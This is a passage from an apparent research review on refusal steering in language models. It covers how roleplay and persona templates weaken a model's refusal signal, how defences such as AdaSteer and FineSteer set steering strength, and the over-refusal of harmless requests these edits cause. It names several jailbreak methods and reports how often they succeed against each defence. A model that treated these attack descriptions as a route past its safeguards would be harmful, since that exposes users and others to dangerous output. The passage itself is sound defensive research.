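An attack such as PAIR rewrites the request, so it changes both the content and the framing. Chowdhury and colleagues kept the request fixed. They took harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar collection, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each with the same topic and grammatical form. They then put both into four roleplay templates: an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise and a historical case study. Across Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, the templates reduced average refusal rates from between 41.0% and 99.4% to between 0% and 10.4%.

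They then measured how well activations separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones. Let $r$ be the mean activation for harmful requests minus the mean for their harmless counterparts, without a template, and let $\delta$ be the same difference inside a template. The projection score is the share of the original difference that remains along its original direction:

$$\rho(\delta \mid r) = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

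The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means the template left the difference along $r$ at full strength, and a score of 0 means none of it remains. The score was computed once over the tokens of the request and once over the fixed tokens that open the reply.

An invented example with two dimensions shows what the score measures. Suppose that, without a template, the tokens that open the reply average $(5, 3)$ for harmful requests and $(1, 1)$ for harmless ones, so $r = (4, 2)$. Inside a template the averages are $(2, 6)$ and $(2, 5)$, so $\delta = (0, 1)$. Then

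$$\rho = \frac{0 \cdot 4 + 1 \cdot 2}{4^2 + 2^2} = \frac{2}{20} = 0.1$$

The score is low here because the new difference is only 22% as long as the old one and its cosine similarity to the old one is only 0.45. Multiplying the two gives 0.1. If the template had left $\delta = (4, 0)$, the score would be 16/20, or 0.8.

The real scores are similar. On AdvBench, in the last quarter of the layers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, requests that the models stopped refusing under the template scored 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. Requests they still refused scored 0.26 to 0.30 at the start of the reply. Qwen3 had no remaining refusals to compare, but the requests it stopped refusing had similar scores of 0.76 and 0.07. On HarmBench, requests that the first three models stopped refusing scored 0.79 to 0.85 at the request and 0.17 to 0.25 at the start of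 the reply, while those they still refused scored 0.35 to 0.40 at the start of the reply.

So the models still separated harmful from harmless requests at the request itself, but much less where the reply begins. Chowdhury and colleagues call this "safety-relay attenuation". On AdvBench, the difference shrank by about 70% even when the models still refused, so a model can refuse with a small part of it left.

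Some of the contrast between the two positions arises because later tokens cannot affect a token's activation, so instructions placed after the request cannot change the activations at the request. The comparison between lost and surviving refusals is more informative because it holds the position fixed. It sometimes includes few surviving refusals (only 4 of Llama's 457 AdvBench refusals survived the academic template), but the gap remained when the analysis left out templates with few surviving refusals and used one common $r$ for both groups.

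The original comparison also changed the system prompt. In Llama and both Qwen models, prompts without a template had the system message "You are a helpful assistant", and prompts with a template had no system message, so the scores for those models reflect both changes. Gemma had no system message in either condition, and its scores were similar: 0.80 at the request, 0.11 at the start of the reply, and 0.26 at the start of the reply when the model still refused. The missing system message is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although nobody has measured how much it contributes in the other models.

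The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B with the security-exercise template. For requests that went from refusal to a harmful answer, the score was 0.74 at the request and 0.07 at the start of the reply. In the three smaller models, automatically generated roleplay prompts gave scores of 0.88 to 0.94 at the request and 0.05 to 0.09 at the start of the reply.

All of these scores concern the first claim. They measure only the gap between harmful and harmless requests, but steering also depends on the level of the refusal signal. In the invented example, the template moved both averages, and shifting both by the same amount would not change the score.

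### Pushing the activations back

Chowdhury and colleagues also tried to reverse the change, which brings their work closer to the second claim. Their repair vector is $r - \delta$, the part of the difference that the template removed. They ran the model on templated harmful prompts and added this vector in one layer, at the tokens that open the reply.

In the example, $r - \delta = (4, 1)$. Adding it moves the harmful average from $(2, 6)$ to $(6, 7)$, which again differs from the harmless average $(2, 5)$ by $(4, 2)$.

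The best settings restored refusal in 100% of cases in Llama, for all four templates and both sets of requests. The best AdvBench results were 92.3% to 100% in Gemma and 71.1% to 100% in Qwen2.5, depending on the template. These figures are upper limits because the vector was tested on the same requests used to create it, and each figure is the best of many combinations of layer and strength.

Even so, the repair test counts against a strong version of the second claim, that a template makes a model insensitive to added vectors, because a vector fitted to the template can work very well. The test is weaker evidence about a defender's vector, which comes from bare requests. Success under one template also does not guarantee success under another. On Qwen3, the best repair raised refusal on AdvBench by 99.2 percentage points under the security-exercise template but by only 0.2 under the military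 one. The experiment used a single strength for that model, so a larger one might have worked better.

A second experiment built vectors from one set of requests and tested them on another. It split each template into a persona, a scenario and the task instructions that follow the request. For each part, the vector was the average activation without that part minus the average with it, so adding the vector should partly undo the part's effect. The table shows the percentage-point change in harmful answers, averaged over two templates and two separately edited layers.

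| Model | Undo scenario, no persona in prompt | Undo scenario, persona in prompt | Undo task instructions, no persona in prompt | Undo task instructions, persona in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | −14.1 | −29.4 | +1.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | −68.1 | −33.1 | −10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | −10.1 | −10.9 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +0.4 | −35.0 | +2.6 |

The edits mostly worked less well when a persona was also in the prompt, although Gemma's scenario edit kept nearly all of its effect. These results don't directly test the second claim, because each column has its own vectors rather than the same vector in two settings. The edits also have different targets. Undoing the scenario moves the activations towards prompts with only the task instructions in one column, and towards prompts with the task instructions and a persona in the other. In a related test on Llama,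 Gemma and Qwen2.5, the task instructions alone got harmful answers 26.4% of the time, compared with 50.9% when a persona was added, so a smaller drop is to be expected when the persona is there.

At least 230 of the 258 test requests had appeared in earlier analyses, which could have influenced the choice of layers. A language model labelled the answers, with no independent human audit.

The same edits also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Undoing the scenario, with no persona in the prompt, raised refusal of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. In Llama, nearly all of the increase came from layer 13. The edit there lowered harmful answers by 91.1 points under the military template and 70.9 under the security-exercise one, but raised refusal of harmless requests by 65.5 and 67.1 points. At layer 12, the edit lowered harmful answers by 31.0 and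 24.8 points and raised refusal of harmless requests by about 1 point or less.

The algebra partly explains this drawback. In the example, the repair restored the difference only because the harmless average didn't change. Adding $(4, 1)$ to the harmless prompts as well moves their average to $(6, 6)$ and leaves the difference at $(0, 1)$. A fixed vector added to every input cancels out in the subtraction, so at the layer where it is added, it can't restore the separation that the template removed and can only push all inputs towards refusal.

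A correction can be more selective if it depends on the request. In Llama, under the security-exercise template, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 with their outputs for the same request without the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points, and refusal of harmless requests rose by only 0.4 points. This is a laboratory test, because it needs a second run without the scenario, and a real defence would not know which text to remove.

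The harmless counterparts were also poor controls inside these templates. In the scenario test, the judge labelled 39.7% of Llama's answers to them as harmful before any edit, so refusing a harmless counterpart does not always mean losing a harmless answer. Those answers may have included unsafe additions that the template invited, or the judge may have mislabelled them.

The most direct evidence on how a ready-made refusal vector performs under attack is a baseline in *HARC*, where Chua and colleagues tested Lee and colleagues' conditional steering method against PAIR, CodeAttack, a persuasion attack and a nested-fiction attack. The average attack success rate fell only from 43.0% to 35.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 58.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. CodeAttack's success rate in Llama barely changed, from 35.0% to 34.3%. Llama's refusals also rose from 10.9% to 28.3% on XSTest, a set of harmless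 prompts that resemble harmful ones.

That is a weak defence, but the cause is unclear. The detector may have missed the attacks, so the method never added the vector, or the vector may have been added but been too weak. There is also no result for the same requests without an attack, and the large gain that Lee and colleagues reported on bare harmful prompts came from a different model and different requests. A direct test of the second claim would add one vector at several strengths to the same requests, with and without a template, and compare how much the effect changes with strength.

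## Why does one fixed steering strength fail across jailbreaks?

When a jailbreak template weakens a model's own refusal signal, a larger steering strength can compensate. But the larger strength also pushes harmless requests toward refusal, and some of those start closer to refusal than the jailbreak does.

### A threshold in one dimension

Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's position along the refusal direction is at least 10, and each unit of steering strength adds 1 to that position. The positions below are invented.

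| Request | Position without steering | At strength 3 | At strength 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8 | 11: model refuses | 17: model refuses |
| The same request in a jailbreak template | 2 | 5: model answers | 11: model refuses |
| Harmless request | 4 | 7: model answers | 13: model refuses |

A strength of 3 would seem sufficient to a developer who tests only plain requests. But the jailbreak needs at least 8, and the model answers the harmless request only below 6, so no fixed strength handles all three requests correctly. The vector moves every input by the same amount, so its relative steerability is 1 and rebuilding it would not help. The conflict arises because the harmless request starts closer to refusal than the jailbreak does. If the harmless request started at 0, any strength from 8 up to just under 10 would work.

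Varying the strength with the input's starting position doesn't solve the problem either. The rule $\lambda = 10 - x$, where $x is that position, moves every input to the threshold, so the model refuses the harmless request too. The defence needs a second measurement that distinguishes the jailbreak from the harmless request.

The same steering vector has very uneven effects on real attacks. *BarrierSteer* (2026) includes a baseline called ActAdd, which adds a steering vector to Qwen2-1.5B. ActAdd lowered the attack success rate from 17.5% to 6.25% on plain harmful requests and from 27.5% to 7.5% on AutoDAN, which evolves readable templates with a genetic algorithm. It barely changed the rates for two other optimisation attacks, AutoPrompt (30% to 27.5%) and GBDA (28.25% to 26.75%). The rate for GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters, rose from 47.5% to 51.25%. Most of these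 scores are multiples of 1.25, which suggests 80 prompts per attack, so the rise for GCG may be only three prompts.

### Turning up the strength

Increasing the steering strength helps only up to a point. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steered two small Qwen3 models at a range of strengths. Refusal of unsafe requests peaked at a strength of about 0.3 to 0.5, reaching 90–95% in the 4-billion-parameter model and 40–77% in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. At higher strengths it fell to near zero, probably because steering disrupted the model's processing. Refusal of safe requests also rose with strength, reaching about 52% on XSTest in the larger model.

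*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that the directions shared a trade-off between refusal and over-refusal across the whole range of strengths. Directions for safety refusals approached their maximum at lower strengths than directions for refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests. The directions behaved almost identically at high strength but remained distinguishable at moderate strength, so a developer who compares them only at high strength may miss a more selective one.

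Whoever sets the steering strength has to decide how much over-refusal is acceptable. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tried refusal steering at strengths of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5 against six jailbreaks and chose 0.3, which worsened the XSTest result by about 10 percentage points.

Sometimes no fixed strength stops a jailbreak without also making the model refuse many harmless requests. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied prefill attacks, where the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. It added a harm direction at every token of the reply while Qwen2.5-1.5B was under attack, and varied both layer and strength. The best settings made the model refuse 71–83% of harmful requests, but also 40–50% of harmless ones, and the largest strengths destroyed the output. A monitor that only read the same representation caught every attacked harmful prompt with no false alarms. The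 model's activations therefore contained enough information to separate harmful from harmless requests, but steering didn't use it because it added the same vector to both.

The trade-off also appears when developers steer in the opposite direction, to make a model refuse fewer harmless requests. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that models steered this way generally still refused plain harmful requests, but that refusal collapsed under jailbreaks. A possible reason, under the threshold picture, is that plain harmful requests start far enough above the threshold to stay above it after steering, while jailbreak prompts that the model only just refuses fall below it.

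### How AdaSteer sets the strength

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, replace the fixed strength with two numbers that depend on the input. They begin with plain harmful requests, some of which the model refuses and some of which it answers. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation, at the last token, of the harmful requests the model answered. The method uses two directions that start from this point:

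$$d_R = \mu_{\text{refused harmful}} - \mu, \qquad d_H = \mu_{\text{answered harmless}} - \mu$$

The rejection direction $d_R$ comes from comparing two groups of harmful requests, so most of what marks a request as harmful should cancel out. The harmfulness direction $d_H$ uses two groups of requests that the model answered, which should cancel out most of what marks a refusal. Despite its name, $d_H$ points towards harmless requests, so a higher position along it means a less harmful input. There are only 15 answered harmful requests for Llama-3.1-8B, 13 for Qwen2.5-7B and 5 for Gemma-2-9B, and each model's other groups are the same size.

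An input with activation $h$ has a position along each direction:

$$p_R = (h - \mu)\cdot d_R, \qquad p_H = (h - \mu)\cdot d_H$$

Zhao, Guo and colleagues took harmful requests that the model answered, steered the model at various strengths, and recorded the strength that made it refuse. Inputs that lay further against the rejection direction needed more strength, and the relation was almost linear. They call this the Rejection Law. A refusal threshold would also produce a linear relation, as in the invented example, where the required strength is $10 - x$.

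Their Harmfulness Law concerns the second direction. Jailbreaks lie further towards the harmful side than harmless requests do, so the less harmful an input looks, the stronger the push back towards compliance should be. They fitted this second strength on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, by finding how much compliance steering made it answer. The full method is

$$\lambda_R = w_R\, p_R + b_R, \qquad \lambda_H = w_H\, p_H + b_H$$

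$$h' = h + \lambda_R\, d_R + \lambda_H\, v_H$$

where $v_H$ is the compliance vector. The paper calls the fitting "logistic regression", but both formulas are straight lines, with upper and lower limits because extreme strengths can break the output. Each position comes from one layer (8 and 13 in Llama), while the vectors act at all layers and token positions.

In Llama, $w_R = -0.02$ and $b_R = -1.2$, and the strength is limited to between 0.08 and 0.22. An input at $-70$ gets a strength of $-0.02 \times (-70) - 1.2 = 0.20$. An input at $-50$ would get $-0.20$, which the lower limit raises to 0.08. The strength rises from 0.08 at $-64$ to 0.22 at $-71$, so any input outside that narrow range gets either the minimum or the maximum.

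The compliance vector is the projection $v_H = d_R d_R^{\top} d_H$, which is a multiple of $d_R$ because $d_R^{\top} d_H is a single number. AdaSteer therefore measures two directions but pushes along only one at each layer, and the harmfulness measurement controls how much of the push towards refusal to cancel. An ablation by Zhao, Guo and colleagues is consistent with this reading. When they replaced $v_H$ with the reversed rejection vector in Llama, the average defence success rate was 92.14%, compared with 91.86% for the full method, and compliance with harmless requests fell only from 97.80% to 95.20%.

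Removing the compliance vector altogether did much more damage. Llama still stopped 91.57% of the attacks, but its compliance with harmless requests fell to 74.35%. Compliance also fell to 79.60% in Qwen and 90.15% in Gemma. This is the failure in the invented example, where setting the strength only by distance from refusal makes the model refuse harmless requests too.

### Where the inputs lie

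The next table gives average positions and strengths in Llama-3.1-8B for inputs that the model answered before steering. The last two rows cover harmless requests: XSTest prompts that look harmful and ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval.

| Input | Position on $d_R$ | Strength $\lambda_R$ | Position on $d_H$ | Strength $\lambda_H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | −74.84 | 0.22 | −17.36 | 0.03 |
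| Ciphers | −72.16 | 0.20 | −12.78 | 0.10 |
| Multilingual | −68.85 | 0.17 | −14.74 | 0.07 |
| GCG | −26.36 | 0.08 | −17.01 | 0.01 |
| XSTest | −40.65 | 0.08 | 18.36 | 0.32 |
| AlpacaEval | −50.96 | 0.09 | 5.98 | 0.22 |

Most of the attacks lie further from refusal than the harmless requests do, so a fixed strength large enough to make the model refuse these attacks can also make it refuse harmless requests. GCG is an exception because it lies closer to refusal than either harmless set. The harmfulness direction separates all the attacks from the harmless requests, so AdaSteer can use it to undo the push toward refusal on harmless requests.

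Position along the rejection direction is only a rough guide to how dangerous an attack is. AIM, a roleplay template that gives the model an amoral persona, has an average position of −71.77, almost the same as ciphers, but undefended Llama stopped 57% of AIM prompts and none of the cipher prompts. The averages include only prompts that got through, which may partly explain this mismatch.

The pattern is similar in Gemma, where harmless inputs average 37 to 54 on the rejection direction and jailbreaks average 22 to 30. In Qwen, however, the ranges overlap, at 122 to 133 for harmless inputs and 114 to 133 for jailbreaks, and the harmfulness direction does not clearly separate them either. Zhao, Guo and colleagues attribute AdaSteer's good results in Qwen to further tuning on validation data, so those results support the two laws less strongly.

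### Seven attacks on three models

Each of the seven attacks used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. Besides AIM, AutoDAN, GCG and ciphers, the attacks included translation into languages with little training data; Jailbroken, a group of handmade attacks that use encodings such as Base64; and ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it in a task such as completing code.

Among the steering baselines, Jailbreak Antidote shifts a small share of the activation's components along a safety direction, while Surgical uses a vector for false refusals with the part tied to true refusals removed. Two other baselines, InferAligner and CAST (the conditional method of Lee and colleagues), steer only when an input passes a test. The table gives selected defence success rates in percent, then the averages over all seven attacks.

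| Model and attack | Undefended | Jailbreak Antidote | Surgical | InferAligner | CAST | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, AIM | 57 | 92 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1, AutoDAN | 30 | 100 | 75 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1, ciphers | 0 | 61 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1, multilingual | 67 (probably 22) | 44 | 82 | 82 | 46 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5, AIM | 92 | 88 | 94 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
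| Qwen2.5, GCG | 88 | 100 | 82 | 98 | 68 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5, ReNeLLM | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 1 | 96 |
| Gemma-2, AIM | 6 | 6 | 99 | 31 | 8 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1, average | 38.14 | 76.57 | 75.71 | 71.86 | 63.43 | 91.86 |
| Qwen2.5, average | 41.43 | 69.57 | 40.00 | 65.86 | 42.00 | 91.71 |
| Gemma-2, average | 30.29 | 41.57 | 79.00 | 70.71 | 34.14 | 85.86 |

The baselines' effectiveness varies widely between attacks. In Llama, CAST stopped every AIM and AutoDAN prompt but no cipher prompts. In Gemma, Jailbreak Antidote gave no added protection against AIM, while Surgical stopped nearly all AIM prompts. Testing CAST only on the two template attacks, AIM and AutoDAN, would have missed its failure on ciphers.

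The published score of 67% for undefended Llama on multilingual attacks is probably a misprint. The seven published scores average 44.57%, but the published average is 38.14%, which is exactly what they would average if the 67 were 22. Jailbreak Antidote and CAST score 44% and 46% on these attacks, so they seem to make the model less safe only if the 67% is correct. CAST's results in Qwen are better evidence that a defence can lower the score, because it stopped 80% of AIM prompts and 68% of GCG prompts, compared with 92% and 88% without it.

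AdaSteer had the highest average defence success rate in all three models without causing much over-refusal. The share of harmless requests that the models fully answered, averaged over XSTest and a similar set called OKTest, rose from 94.40% to 97.85% in Llama and from 86.25% to 92.80% in Gemma. It fell from 95.00% to 91.10% in Qwen, the model where the two directions separated inputs worst. Surgical lowered this share to 82.35% in Llama. AdaSteer also raised the average defence success rate from 23.86% to 80.29% in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 59.57% to 93.71% in a 14-billion-parameter version.

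The comparison favours AdaSteer in some ways. Its developers ran the rival methods themselves, although they varied the settings of Jailbreak Antidote and Surgical in Llama and found the usual trade-off between safety and over-refusal. They also tuned AdaSteer's strengths on harmless prompts and four popular handwritten jailbreak templates from the website that supplied AIM. None of the test prompts appeared in that set, but AIM was a similar kind of attack to those templates.

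The baseline scores are also a poor test of fixed strength alone, because InferAligner and CAST may fail to detect an attack and therefore not steer at all. Zhao, Guo and colleagues explain CAST's results this way, noting that its detector can mistake a jailbreak for a harmless prompt.

### Conflicting scores for the same defences

*FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested another adaptive method on the same three models, with six of the seven attacks. Many of its baseline scores contradict those in the AdaSteer study.

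| Model and attack | Defence | Score in the AdaSteer study | Score in the FineSteer study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, AIM | Surgical | 99 | 2 |
| Gemma-2, AIM | CAST | 8 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1, ciphers | Jailbreak Antidote | 61 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1, ciphers | CAST | 0 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5, AIM | None | 92 | 25 |

The FineSteer scores are probably not an independent check, because those for undefended Llama and for Jailbreak Antidote, Surgical and CAST on Llama exactly match the scores in *AlphaSteer* (2025) on every attack. The AlphaSteer and AdaSteer papers report very different results for the same defences, even though they share three authors.

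Some of the disagreement may come from scoring. In the AdaSteer study, GPT-4o judged only whether an answer explicitly rejected the question, while the FineSteer study's judge had to count any harmful instructions as a successful jailbreak, even alongside a refusal. In *AlphaSteer*'s cipher tests, undefended Llama scored 0% when GPT-4o was the judge and 100% when the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 was. *AlphaSteer* attributes the gap to Llama Guard, which labelled an answer safe even though the model had not refused. The studies may also have used different layers and strengths. Weng and colleagues fixed the layers at 15 and 16 for every method and model.

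It would therefore be unwise to rank the baselines or to treat any one as weak against a particular attack. In both studies, though, the same defence often scores near 100 on one attack and far lower on another.

### Is the vector wrong for ciphers and code?

Weng and colleagues explain the unevenness differently. They argue that a fixed vector does badly on ciphers and ReNeLLM because its refusal signal comes from ordinary text, while these attacks use encoded text and code. If they are right, the vector points the wrong way for such inputs, and changing its strength won't be enough.

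FineSteer accordingly changes the vector as well as deciding when to use it. Its gate finds the few directions along which the activations of harmful training requests vary most, and collects them in a matrix $V$. For a new input $h$, it computes the share of the squared distance from the training mean $m$ that lies along those directions:

$$s(h) = \frac{\lVert V^{\top}(h - m)\rVert^2}{\lVert h - m\rVert^2}$$

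A high share turns steering on. The method then clusters the activation differences between preferred and undesired responses to the training requests and uses the centre of each cluster as a prototype vector. It mixes these prototypes with weights that depend on the input, and a small network adds a final correction. FineSteer's defence success rate averaged 98.14% in Llama, 99.28% in Qwen and 98.85% in Gemma. Compliance on XSTest fell only slightly, from 92.8% without the defence to 90.6% with it in Llama, and from 96.4% to 96.0% in Qwen.

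Other results in the same study count against the explanation. BiPO learns one fixed vector through preference optimisation and adds it to every input. It stopped 100% of cipher and ReNeLLM prompts in Llama and Qwen, so a single direction can work against both. But the vector also reduced compliance on XSTest to 8.4% in Llama and 7.2% in Qwen, and lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 87% to 16%.

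BiPO's vector is learned, so it doesn't show that the usual difference-in-means vector points the right way. Two other results suggest that the usual vector does. *AlphaSteer* reports that a refusal vector stopped 100% of prompts from each of the seven attacks it tested in Llama, including ciphers and ReNeLLM, according to both judges. In the AdaSteer study's ablation without the compliance vector, the only push came from a difference-in-means vector built on plain requests. It stopped 96% of ciphers and 81% of ReNeLLM prompts in Llama, with a strength that varied between inputs. A difference-in-means vector can therefore stop encoded requests, but the push that stops them can also stop many harmless requests.

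FineSteer's ablation in Qwen supports this. With one fixed vector and a gate that decides when to steer, the model stopped 88% of ReNeLLM prompts, up from 4% without a defence. Replacing the fixed vector with an input-specific one raised this to 97%. Without the gate, the defence still stopped 97%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell to 34%, compared with 95% for the full method, so in this test the model needed the gate to remain usable.

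## How do personas interfere with refusal steering?

A persona could counteract a refusal vector in two ways. It could only weaken the model's refusal signal, as roleplay templates do, in which case steering more strongly towards refusal should restore it. Or it could also add a component of its own that pulls the model back into character even while the refusal vector is active, in which case a defender would have to suppress the persona as well. The most direct test supports the second explanation in one model, but the results vary a lot between models.

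### Adding refusal and suppressing the persona

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, ran this test on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model that carries information between tokens in a running state instead of through attention. They built a refusal vector by difference in means, using each layer's new output before the model adds it to the residual stream. A detector reads the prompt once, and if it classifies the prompt as harmful, the method adds the refusal vector throughout the reply. They call this combination of detector and steering a gate.

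Without a defence, a roleplay template got harmful answers to 81.5% of 200 requests. The gate, acting on eight layers, lowered this to 30.0%. It worked better against two other attacks, lowering the rate of harmful answers from 98.0% to 5.0% for prefix injection (which dictates how the reply should begin) and from 87.0% to 16.5% for fictional framing.

Roleplay was harder to stop, perhaps because steering changed how replies began more reliably than how they continued. With steering, 169 of the 200 replies opened with a refusal disclaimer, compared with 13 without it, but some then went on to give the harmful answer. Bosco and Srinivasan think the persona, which is still in the prompt, draws the model back into character as it writes. Stronger steering suppressed this drift but also degraded the text.

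They therefore computed a persona direction, the change that the roleplay text makes to the activations of a harmful request, and suppressed it.

| Intervention in Falcon-Mamba-7B | Harmful answers to roleplay prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Suppress the persona, one layer | 79.5% |
| Add refusal, one layer | 38.0% |
| Add refusal, eight layers | 30.0% |
| Add refusal and suppress the persona, one layer | 17.5% |

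Suppressing the persona helped by 2 percentage points on its own and by 20.5 points when the refusal vector was also active. This fits the idea that the persona interferes with refusal steering and that a refusal vector does not cancel the persona. But none of the four single-layer conditions (including no intervention) paired the refusal vector with a random second direction, so part of the gain could come from disturbing the roleplay prompt in some other way.

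Suppressing the persona direction also doesn't undo everything the template does. With the direction suppressed, Falcon-Mamba still gave harmful answers 79.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% for plain harmful requests in another test by the same researchers. The template probably weakens refusal as well as adding a persona, and an edit at one layer removes only part of its effect.

These rates come from replies of 64 tokens. When Bosco and Srinivasan ran the refusal-only gate for 256 tokens, roleplay succeeded 55.0% of the time and only 23.5% of replies were coherent. Lower strengths kept the text coherent but gave no protection. The 17.5% figure for the combined edit therefore describes only the start of an answer and may not hold for a full one.

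Other evidence suggests that a persona involves more than weakened refusal. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained malicious characters into Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They found that prompts matching a character's disposition could activate that character without an explicit roleplay instruction. However, these models were specially trained, and the finding doesn't show how a refusal vector would perform.

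### The angle between persona and refusal

In Falcon-Mamba, the persona direction has a cosine of −0.30 with the refusal direction. If the persona only weakened refusal, the cosine would be −1. The squared cosine is the share of the persona vector's squared length that lies along the refusal direction, here 9%. A refusal vector of any strength can't cancel the other 91%.

| Model | Where the directions come from | Persona–refusal cosine | Share along refusal |
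|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | Layer output | −0.30 | 9% |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | Layer output | −0.30 | 9% |
| RWKV-6 (recurrent) | Layer's time-mixing output | −0.49 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream | +0.52 to +0.65 | 27–42% |
| Mistral-7B | Residual stream | +0.74 | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention output | +0.08 | under 1% |
| Mistral-7B | Attention output | −0.11 | 1% |

The roleplay text moves activations in the residual stream of the two transformers towards refusal, which seems odd for a jailbreak. This may be because the refusal direction comes from harmful and harmless requests and so partly represents harmfulness. The roleplay text could make a prompt look more harmful while making the model less likely to refuse. Similarly, Chua and colleagues found that successful DAN prompts in Llama had a high harmfulness signal and a low refusal signal before the reply.

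The clearly negative cosines, from −0.30 to −0.49, all come from non-transformer models, and the large positive ones all come from the residual stream of transformers. The table therefore doesn't show that architecture alone determines the sign. In the same transformers, the cosine is nearly zero at the attention output. Most published refusal vectors come from the transformer residual stream, where the two directions overlap, so the opposed directions in Falcon-Mamba are poor evidence about how a persona would affect those vectors.

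Overlap between the persona and refusal directions also makes it harder to combine adding refusal with removing the persona. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.76, projecting out the persona removes 0.76², or 58%, of what the defender has just added along the refusal direction. At a cosine of −0.02, it removes almost nothing. Mistral-7B had these cosines in the residual stream and at the attention output, respectively, for a stronger persona attack that succeeded 97.0% of the time without a defence. At the attention output, adding refusal lowered the success rate to 77.0%, removing the persona lowered it to 96.0%, and doing both lowered it to 5.0%. In the residual stream, the attack succeeded 100.0% of the time even with both.

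Bosco and Srinivasan attribute the difference to the overlap, but that may not be the only cause. A refusal vector computed in Mistral's residual stream also did worse than one from the attention output against prefix injection, where there was no persona to remove. When they added the same attention-output vector to either the residual stream or the attention output, the results were statistically indistinguishable. Where a developer computes the vector therefore seems to matter more than where they add it.

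### The combined edit in other models

Even within Falcon-Mamba, countering a persona attack does not always require a second direction. Adding the refusal direction alone lowered the stronger persona attack's success rate from 98.0% to 11.0%, so the persona component mattered much less for this template than for another.

On Mistral, the combined edit only lowered the original roleplay template's success rate from 86.0% to 51.0%. In a separate test with different settings, the refusal edit alone raised the success rate of the same kind of attack from 63.5% to 78.0%.

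In RWKV-6, the detector flagged every plain harmful request but none of the same requests inside a DAN template, so it did not trigger steering for those. When Bosco and Srinivasan applied the edits anyway, adding refusal lowered attack success from 19.0% to 8.0%, but suppressing the persona raised it to 77.5%. Combining the two edits gave 57.0%, so suppressing the persona made attacks on this model more successful even when refusal was added.

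The results were less informative for Zamba2-7B, which combines attention with a state-space model. The roleplay attack never succeeded against the undefended model, so the edit could not lower its success rate. Adding refusal raised attack success to 5.0%, and the combined edit raised it to 8.3%. These results show that the edit can do harm, but not whether it would help against a persona attack that works on Zamba2.

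A developer therefore can't assume that suppressing a persona will help in a new model. The combined edit may need a different persona direction for each attack, and the developer has to check that removing that direction doesn't make the model less safe.

### A fixed refusal works as well as the gate

Steering Falcon-Mamba without the detector gave the same attack success rate as steering with it, but made the model refuse 86.0% of harmless prompts worded to sound harmful. With the detector, the model refused 12.0% of these prompts, the same as without a defence. So the refusal vector stops the attack, and the detector prevents steering on most harmless prompts.

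But once a detector has flagged a prompt, a developer can return a fixed refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan compared this with their steering gate, using the same detector for both, and found no advantage for steering. Both systems lowered attack success from 100% to 0% by a phrase-based count. On OR-Bench-hard, a difficult set of harmless prompts, the gate refused 46.3%, the fixed-refusal system 47.5%, and the undefended model 32.5%.

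The fixed refusal would probably have worked better than steering against roleplay attacks. The gate and the version without a detector both let 30.0% of these attacks succeed, which suggests that the detector flagged nearly all of the roleplay prompts. A fixed refusal would have stopped every flagged prompt, while the steered model could still go back to complying. Steering may still be useful for studying how refusal works, or for keeping a reply helpful when a fixed refusal would end the exchange.

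### An axis built from 275 roles

A persona direction from one jailbreak template may represent details of that template. Lu and colleagues used a much broader set of characters to measure how far Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had moved from their default assistant persona.

Lu and colleagues collected 275 roles, including gamers, oracles and hives, and had a language model write five system prompts for each. Each target model then answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. Another model judged whether the replies fully played the role, partly played it or did not play it. The researchers averaged the residual-stream activations across the tokens of replies that fully played the role and, separately, of replies that partly played it.

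The Assistant Axis is the average activation of default replies minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

Here $\bar h_r$ is the vector for one role and $R$ is the number of roles. This is again a difference in means, but it contrasts the default assistant with other characters instead of harmful requests with harmless ones. The result resembles the direction along which the role vectors differ most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer in all three models.

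In simulated conversations about therapy and philosophy, the model's persona drifts along this axis. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen returned to its normal range after the user asked for several practical explanations, and then refused a harmful request in half of the attempts.

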